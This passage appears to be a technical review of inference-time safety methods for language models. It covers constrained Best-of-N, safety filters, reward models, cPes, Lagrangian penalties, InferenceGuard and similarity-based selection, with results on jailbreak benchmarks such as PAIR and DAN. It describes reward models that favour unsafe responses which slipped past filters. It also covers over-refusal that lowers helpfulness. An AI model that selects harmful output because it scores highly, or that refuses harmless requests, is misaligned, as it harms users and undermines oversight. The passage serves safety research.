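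The failure rate rose from 0.023 at N = 1 to 0.9996 at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. At N = 8,192, about 3,200 safe responses and 82 unsafe ones pass the filter, a ratio of 39 to 1. An unsafe response is still selected because the best unsafe one scores around 2.6 and the best safe one around 1.5.

When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on both kinds of response, the failure rate fell to zero by N = 32. With a standard deviation of 0.6 on unsafe responses, the failure rate rose to 70% at N = 8,192. A large N is therefore harmless when the reward model is about equally reliable on both kinds of response and the safe ones are clearly better. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it cannot show whether real reward models make the damaging kind of error.

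### The experiment with language models

The main experiment used harmful requests from three public collections: JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. Wachi and colleagues set aside 179 prompts for choosing settings and tested on the other 714. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses of up to 512 tokens to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3 8B filtered out those with a safety score below 0.95. A classifier from the HarmBench project then judged whether the selected response was harmful.

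They ranked the passing responses twice, once with the Beaver reward model and once with a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2. Both tests used the same responses, filter decisions and judge labels, so any difference must come from the ranking. They also repeated the Beaver test with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma 2B, set to pass about the same share of responses as Llama Guard.

Constrained Best-of-N can return an unsafe response only if no safe response passed the filter, or if an unsafe response outscored the safe ones that passed. The table shows how often each happened, as a percentage of the cases where the system answered.

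| Filter and reward model | N | No safe candidate left | Unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 1.0% | 13.8% | 14.8% |

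The first kind of failure, in which none of the sampled responses is safe, does not depend on the reward model. With Llama Guard, extra samples reduced the rate of this failure from 9.1% to 1.6% at N = 256. A reward model that always ranked safe responses first would therefore have had a total failure rate of only 1.6% at that N.

The reward model causes the second kind of failure, which accounted for almost nine in ten of the failures with Beaver at N = 256. In each of these cases, the system returned an unsafe response even though a safe one was available.

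Choosing at random among the passing responses would also select some unsafe ones, so it is the right comparison. As N grew, Beaver's failure rate rose further and further above the rate for random choice. A second judge, the language model GPT-5 mini, graded the selected responses on safety and usefulness. Its grades fell as N grew, even though Beaver's scores rose.

The ShieldGemma test is weaker evidence that failures increase with N, because the failure rate rose by only 2.7 percentage points and the two rates had standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The change in the cause of failure was much clearer. When both safe and unsafe responses had passed the filter, Beaver gave an unsafe one the top score 35% of the time.

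### Why the two reward models gave opposite results

Beaver probably did poorly because Wachi and colleagues used its reward model without its cost model and relied on the filter for safety. Beaver's developers, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the reward model only on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings. In one of their examples, a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness, and the cost model is meant to penalize that answer.

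*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, shows how differently the two halves of this pair behave. Its safety tests check which of two responses a model prefers. The table shows how often each model preferred the right one:

| Test | Right choice | Beaver reward model | Beaver cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 3% | 99% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 28% | 100% |
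| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Answer | 79% | 35% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The reward model almost always ranks an answer to a dangerous request above a refusal, so it will tend to favour any harmful answer the filter misses. The cost model, by contrast, would often favour needless refusals.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained Skywork on a much broader set of preferences, using 26 million comparisons from many sources. The version in this experiment scored 96.7 out of 100 for safety on RewardBench 2. It was also 82.8% accurate on the harmlessness part of the RMB benchmark, in a test designed to resemble Best-of-N selection. These tests differ from the ones in the table, so the scores are not directly comparable with Beaver's, but they suggest that Skywork is far better at recognising harm.

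The experiment compared only two reward models, which also differ in age, training data and underlying language model, so it cannot prove that safety training caused the difference. Still, it suggests that it is risky to rely on the filter for safety and use a reward model that scores only helpfulness. Such a reward model is not trained to give lower scores to harmful responses that the filter missed.

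### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues propose a remedy called constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. It applies the same cautious weighting as InferenceTimePessimism, the method of Huang and colleagues, but only to responses that pass the filter, and it abstains if there are none. It also limits their scores to a fixed range of width R, so that no extreme score can dominate. As in the original method, a smaller β makes the choice more like ordinary Best-of-N. No passing response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under random choice. The failure rate therefore has a limit that does not depend on N:

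failure rate ≤ κ + √((R/β)·κ(1 − κ))

In the simulation, κ = 0.025, R = 4 and β = 1, so the formula gives a limit of 34%. The cap on individual responses implies a tighter limit in this case, 12.5% (five times 2.5%). The actual failure rate was much lower than either limit, between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. Lowering β raised the failure rate at N = 8,192 to 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02.

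cPes limits amplification but does nothing about contamination. If all the passing responses had the same score, it would choose among them at random and fail at the rate κ. The method has no way to tell which passing responses are the filter's mistakes, and it still favours an unsafe response if the reward model does.

Contamination (κ) can be large even if the filter's average error is small. Wachi and colleagues show that κ is at most the filter's mean squared error divided by b²q, where q is the share of responses that pass. With an error of 0.01 and b = 0.95, contamination is at most 1.3% if 83% of responses pass, but at most 11% if only 10% pass. A successful jailbreak can make the pass rate this low because it leaves few safe responses.

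With Beaver, cPes kept the failure rate closer to that of random choice as N grew. With Skywork, it did worse than plain constrained Best-of-N at N = 256, failing on 8.7% of prompts rather than 6.8%. Skywork gave its highest scores more often to safe responses, so picking the top-scoring response helped correct the filter's mistakes. cPes weakened this correction because it reduced the reward model's influence. The 1.9-point difference is about 14 of the 714 prompts, and the experiment used only one value of β.

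Before deciding how much to rely on the reward model, an operator needs to know whether the responses it scores highest are safer than the rest. The operator can label a sample of responses that pass the filter and compare how often safe and unsafe ones get very high scores. This takes many labels when unsafe responses are rare.

### Keeping the safety score in the ranking

A hard filter ignores the safety score once a response has passed. Suppose the minimum safety score is 0.95, a safe response has a safety score of 0.99 and a reward of 2, and an unsafe response has a safety score of 0.96 and a reward of 3. Constrained Best-of-N returns the unsafe response. If the system instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every 0.01 the safety score fell below 1, the safe response would win 1.5 to 1.

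*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind and sets its size with a small calibration set. Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other inference-time methods tested with the penalty, and it came close to models fine-tuned for both. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also combines reward and safety cost in one score. It reports over 90% safe responses at N = 10, compared with 60% for a model trained with Safe RLHF, though some of that gain may come from the paper's own safety fine-tuning.

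A penalty helps only if the safety model scores the unsafe responses it passes at least slightly lower than safe ones. If the unsafe response in the example also scored 0.99, it would still be selected.

### How reliable the failure rates are

The main experiment counts a failure when Llama Guard passes a response that HarmBench's classifier labels harmful. Some of these cases may be disagreements about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that Llama Guard assesses whether the text itself is unsafe, while HarmBench's classifier assesses whether the response is a clear example of what the request asked for. Llama Guard could therefore pass a response that carries out a bad request in harmless-looking text, even though HarmBench's classifier labels it harmful.

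Wan and colleagues compared both classifiers with one person's labels for 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. The person labelled 48 of them harmful.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 of 48 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 of 48 | 6 |

In that data, at most three responses that the person considered harmful could have met the definition of safety hacking, along with at most six that the person did not consider harmful. False alarms could therefore make up a large part of a measured failure rate. HarmBench's classifier also misses many harmful responses, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

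The judge may be especially unreliable on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested several safety classifiers on responses that another classifier had flagged as harmful, using samples in which people had judged half the responses to be harmful. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Two classifiers also disagree in cases of safety hacking, so similar error rates are possible there.

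A constant rate of judging errors cannot explain why failures rose with Beaver and fell with Skywork, because both tests used the same labels. Errors could still exaggerate the rise with Beaver if the judge's false alarms are mostly responses that Beaver scores highly, such as harmless answers that engage with the request. The falling grades from GPT-5 mini provide some independent support for a real decline, but no human checked the results.

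The failure rates also leave out abstentions, which were a good outcome here because every prompt was a harmful request. Llama Guard passed 83% of the responses to the calibration prompts. If it passed a similar share in the test, the 9.1% failure rate at N = 1 corresponds to unsafe answers on about 7.5% of all prompts. At N = 256, the system should rarely abstain, since it did so on only 1.3% of prompts with ShieldGemma. As a share of all prompts, failures would then rise from about 7.5% to 13% with Beaver and fall from about 7.5% to 6.7% with Skywork. Leaving out abstentions thus understates how much safety declined with Beaver and overstates how much it improved with Skywork.

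### Whether tree search would make it worse

Wachi and colleagues suggest that tree search could amplify the filter's errors more than resampling does, because it repeatedly steers the text towards high scores. Their theory does not cover tree search, but the suggestion is plausible because the limits on how far a model's output can shift are much looser for blockwise decoding than for resampling. However, a search guided by a reward model like Skywork might also find safe responses more often. They did not test either possibility.

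## Benchmarks that measure safety and helpfulness together

Every prompt in Wachi and colleagues' main experiment was a harmful request, so a system that refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. A test like this doesn't distinguish a safe assistant from a useless one. Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard, their own search method, with other methods, including an extreme example that used predicted harm to choose each token. On the Beaver model, that method raised the share of safe responses from 75.9% to 98.4%, but the average reward for helpfulness fell from 5.83 to 0.01. Its response to a question about selling counterfeit goods began "There are unfortunately been a significant and steady rise worldwide".

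Picking the safest of N complete responses keeps the text fluent but makes refusals more likely, as the evasive replies in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study suggested. Newer studies therefore report separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

### Subtracting a penalty for harm

The usual remedy is to rank the candidates by

score = r − λc

Here r is the reward for helpfulness, c is the predicted harm (often called the cost), and λ sets how much reward the system will give up to avoid one unit of harm. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model writes three responses:

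| Response | r | c | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives exact quantities for making a toxic gas | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −8 |
| Lists the combinations to avoid | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the dangerous response wins. The useful warning wins for any λ between 0.5 and 3, and above 3 the system refuses.

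Ordinary Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but here their scales matter too. If a new cost model gave scores twice as large, the operator would have to halve λ to get the same choices. A value of λ that works with one pair of scorers may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

With a penalty, a reasonable compromise can also lose at every value of λ. If the warning had a reward of 1.2 instead of 3, the dangerous response would beat it whenever λ was below 1.4, and the refusal would beat it whenever λ was above 1.2. Rejecting responses with a cost above 1 and choosing the highest-reward response from the rest would still select the warning.

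### Setting the penalty from a limit on harm

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, gives a way to choose λ. The operator sets a limit on the average cost, and the method looks for the smallest λ that meets it:

1. Draw 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and score them for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by e^((r − λc)/β), where β controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.
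3. Calculate the weighted average cost. If it is above the limit, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ.
4. Repeat until the average cost meets the limit.

The search is fast because the weighted average cost never rises as λ increases. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and used a value near the top of the results. This took about two minutes.

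They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after training both to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of human preferences with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The table shows how the limit affected Best-of-20 with the Llama model. Costs can be negative, and a lower cost means less predicted harm.

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost of selected responses |
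|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | |

Lowering the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied λ by ten but reduced the average cost by only 0.14. At that point, the system was already picking nearly the least harmful response in each batch. Reducing the cost much further would have required safer candidates, so coverage was again the limiting factor.

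The main tests set the limit at −4 for Llama, which gave a λ of about 0.6, and at 0.8 for Qwen, which gave a λ of 2. The theory behind the calibration describes a weighted random choice among responses, which Best-of-N only approximates. Chittepu and colleagues therefore advise using an N at least as large as the number of responses per calibration prompt.

A limit on the average harm score is a weak safety guarantee, because many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. If 95% of responses have a harm score of −5 and 5% have a score of +10, the average is −4.25, which meets the limit of −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the average can miss rare but severe failures.

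### Calibrated Best-of-N against fine-tuning and token-level guidance

Chittepu and colleagues then compared methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, using separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models to grade the responses. With no penalty, Best-of-N with the Llama model produced highly harmful responses. Raising λ to 2, well above the calibrated value, lowered helpfulness and made the responses only slightly less harmful. The calibrated version balanced helpfulness and safety better than any other inference-time method.

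Best-of-N also compared well with fine-tuning. Its responses were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. SafeDPO trains the model directly on preferences about helpfulness and safety. Safe RLHF, the reinforcement-learning method of Dai and colleagues, had the best balance overall. Best-of-N generated 20 responses for each answer, while a fine-tuned model generates only one.

The three token-level methods all adjusted next-token probabilities using the same combination of reward and cost. They reduced harm, but their responses were less helpful than those of the unguided model. The best of the three used CD-Q, the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues. Chittepu and colleagues did not test CD-Q with blockwise decoding, where it had previously done best, and did not equalize computation across the methods.

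The results were less favourable when GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. It also ranked Safe RLHF first and rated Best-of-N about the same as SafeDPO. But its ratings of Best-of-N hardly changed with λ, so they do not confirm that calibration helped.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini was a poor judge of the trade-off because it mixed up helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73 across all methods and values of λ, compared with 0.13 for the specialised graders. Their argument is plausible, but the specialised graders come from the group that created BeaverTails, so they may share some errors with the scorers that selected the responses. Human ratings would help show which judge's ratings are more accurate.

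### InferenceGuard and its Best-of-N baselines

InferenceGuard replaces the penalty with a safety budget for each response. In the main experiment it works as follows:

1. Write 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Subtract the predicted harm of the new text from each response's budget, which starts at 10.
3. Give a very poor score to any response that has used up its budget, and rank the others by reward.
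4. Keep the best 32, and repeat until the responses reach 128 tokens.

A second version adds a critic, a network with 0.7 billion parameters that reads the language model's internal state. The critic predicts whether a response will finish within its budget and how much reward it will earn.

Ji and colleagues used two selection rules for Best-of-N. One subtracted a penalty, usually with λ = 5, and the other used the same safety budget as InferenceGuard. A response counted as safe if its total predicted harm stayed within the budget.

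| Model | Method | Safe responses | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Best-of-200, penalty | 54.2% | 5.25 | −0.72 | 58 |
| Alpaca | Best-of-500, penalty | 52.2% | 6.04 | −1.27 | 145 |
| Alpaca | Best-of-500, budget | 65.7% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |
| Beaver | Best-of-200, penalty | 85.8% | 6.61 | −3.62 | 58 |
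| Beaver | Best-of-200, budget | 97.8% | 9.01 | −2.98 | 58 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 39 |

The selection rule strongly affected Best-of-N's results. On Beaver, switching from the penalty to the budget with the same 200 samples raised the share of safe responses by 12 percentage points and increased the reward. Part of the reason is that the budget rule directly optimizes the measure of success. Ji and colleagues also did not calibrate λ. On Alpaca, Best-of-200 with the penalty earned less reward than the unmodified model, which suggests that λ was too high for helpfulness.

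The Alpaca results also show that a low average cost can be misleading. Best-of-500 with the penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard, but almost half of its responses exceeded the budget, compared with 9% for InferenceGuard.

Ji and colleagues did not give every method the same amount of compute. On Alpaca, Best-of-500 took twice as long as InferenceGuard and was still 25 points less safe, although its responses earned more reward. On Beaver, Best-of-100 with the budget rule took almost the same time as InferenceGuard. InferenceGuard scored higher on both safety and reward, but its safety lead was less than three points. These times do not include training the critic.

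### What "almost surely" depends on

The title of the InferenceGuard paper refers to almost surely safe alignment, meaning that the probability of an unsafe response is zero. In the proof, exceeding the safety budget carries an infinite penalty. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget would therefore have an infinite expected penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty has zero probability of exceeding it.

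This reasoning is correct, but it assumes that such a policy exists and that the system has found the best one. InferenceGuard only approximates that policy by trying a limited number of continuations, with one more round if they all fail, and it has to return a response even if both rounds fail. This is why 9% of the Alpaca responses could still exceed the budget.

The proof also defines safety by the cost model's score, so a harmful response with a low score counts as safe. It further requires that no piece of text has a negative cost, because otherwise a response could exceed its budget and later text could lower the total again. The cost model's raw scores do not meet this condition, since the unmodified Beaver model's responses averaged −2.89.

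The 100% result on Beaver is an experimental finding on one set of prompts, and the cost model that graded the responses also guided the search. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

### Choosing the response least like the base model

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) selected responses by comparing a safety-trained model with the model it started from, instead of using a reward model or safety classifier. They studied deliberative alignment, in which a student model learns from examples of a stronger model reasoning about safety rules before answering. The study covered seven teachers and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

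They thought unsafe responses were left over from the student's earlier behaviour. They drew eight responses and ran each through both the trained student and the original. They then compared the two models' internal representations of the last token using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system returned the response with the lowest similarity.

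The table shows how much each selection rule reduced attack success on three collections of harmful prompts, relative to a single response. The last two columns show the relative loss of accuracy on mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU). A negative reduction means attacks succeeded more often, and a negative loss means accuracy improved.

| Choice among eight responses | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K loss | MMLU loss |
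|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Highest confidence (self-certainty) | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% | 5.8% |
| Lowest similarity, layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Lowest similarity, best layer | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.3% | −7.8% | −17.6% |

Random choice serves as a control because picking at random from eight independent responses is equivalent to drawing one, so any difference is noise. The differences were small here, so the improvement came from the selection rule and not from drawing more responses. Choosing the most confident response, however, made attacks much more successful.

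After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the layer-12 rule reduced attack success by between 22% and 48%. Random choice appeared to increase it by 25% on WildJailbreak, but that change should be close to zero, so the figure is either a misprint or a sign that these averages are very noisy.

The "best layer" results in the table's last row are too optimistic. Pathmanathan and Huang chose the best layer separately for each model and benchmark, using the benchmark's own results, and they describe the outcome as an upper bound. A real system would have to choose one layer in advance and use it for both jailbreaks and mathematics.

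Another of their tests suggests how much this choice can inflate the results. On models with ordinary instruction training, the layer-12 rule changed attack success by less than 3%, while the best layer appeared to reduce it by 9% to 20%. Some layers may really work better than layer 12, but picking the best one after seeing the scores would produce an apparent gain even if the differences were only noise.

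The layer-12 averages also hide large differences between models. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the teacher, the rule cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 9.8% to 3.3% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student but raised it from 25.0% to 34.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Even for the larger student, MMLU accuracy fell from 57.0% to 42.2%.

The rule gave almost no extra protection against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt after each failure. Attack success went from 68% to 66% for one student and stayed at 18% for the other. Pathmanathan and Huang compared their rule with other measures taken from the models themselves. They did not compare it with a reward model or safety classifier choosing among the same eight responses, so it is unclear whether their rule is better than ordinary Best-of-8.

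### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison should count all the computation each method uses, including scoring, extra models and failed attempts, and report the delay separately. It should also consider the intended use. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* describes a method with one configuration for reliability and another for speed, so a single result could not represent both.

A benchmark should include ordinary Best-of-N, with the same scorer and selection rule as its rivals wherever possible. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) left it out, as did the same researchers' earlier tests of TIDE, their detoxification method. The new method adjusts the prompt as TIDE does, but uses OpenAI's moderation service to guide the changes. Llama 3.1 8B gave flagged responses to 218 of 2,000 jailbreak prompts with no defence, 85 with the best of three rival defences,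 and none with the new method. Each step needs nine responses when the method uses eight altered copies of the prompt, so the missing baseline is Best-of-N with the same total number of responses and the same moderation service as its scorer.

Each method also needs a similar amount of tuning, on prompts that are not in the final test. For Best-of-N, this means choosing N, λ and the sampling temperature, which controls how much the responses vary. Saglam and Kalogerias used a temperature of 0.1, which would leave Best-of-N too little variety to choose from.

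The model that guides the selection should not also judge the final responses. In Saglam and Kalogerias' experiment, the moderation service did both, and the method stopped once the highest harm score fell below 0.1. The result of zero flagged responses therefore shows that the method can pass the moderation service's check, but another judge would have to confirm that the responses are safe. A second automatic judge is useful only if it can distinguish harmful responses from unhelpful ones, so some human checks are also necessary.

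Helpfulness needs its own test on harmless prompts, including ones that sound dangerous. Saglam and Kalogerias included 210 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, but they measured only the harm scores of the responses, so a needless refusal would pass. GSM8K and MMLU can reveal a loss of general ability, but they contain few questions that a cautious model might refuse. A better measure is the share of harmless prompts that get a useful answer.

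A benchmark needs to count abstentions separately, because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system answers 90 of 100 harmful prompts and nine of its answers are unsafe, while another answers only 20 and four are unsafe. The first looks safer if unsafe answers are measured as a share of all answers (10% against 20%), but the second looks safer if they are measured as a share of all prompts (4% against 9%). If the second system also abstains on 70 of 100 harmless prompts, few people would want to use it.
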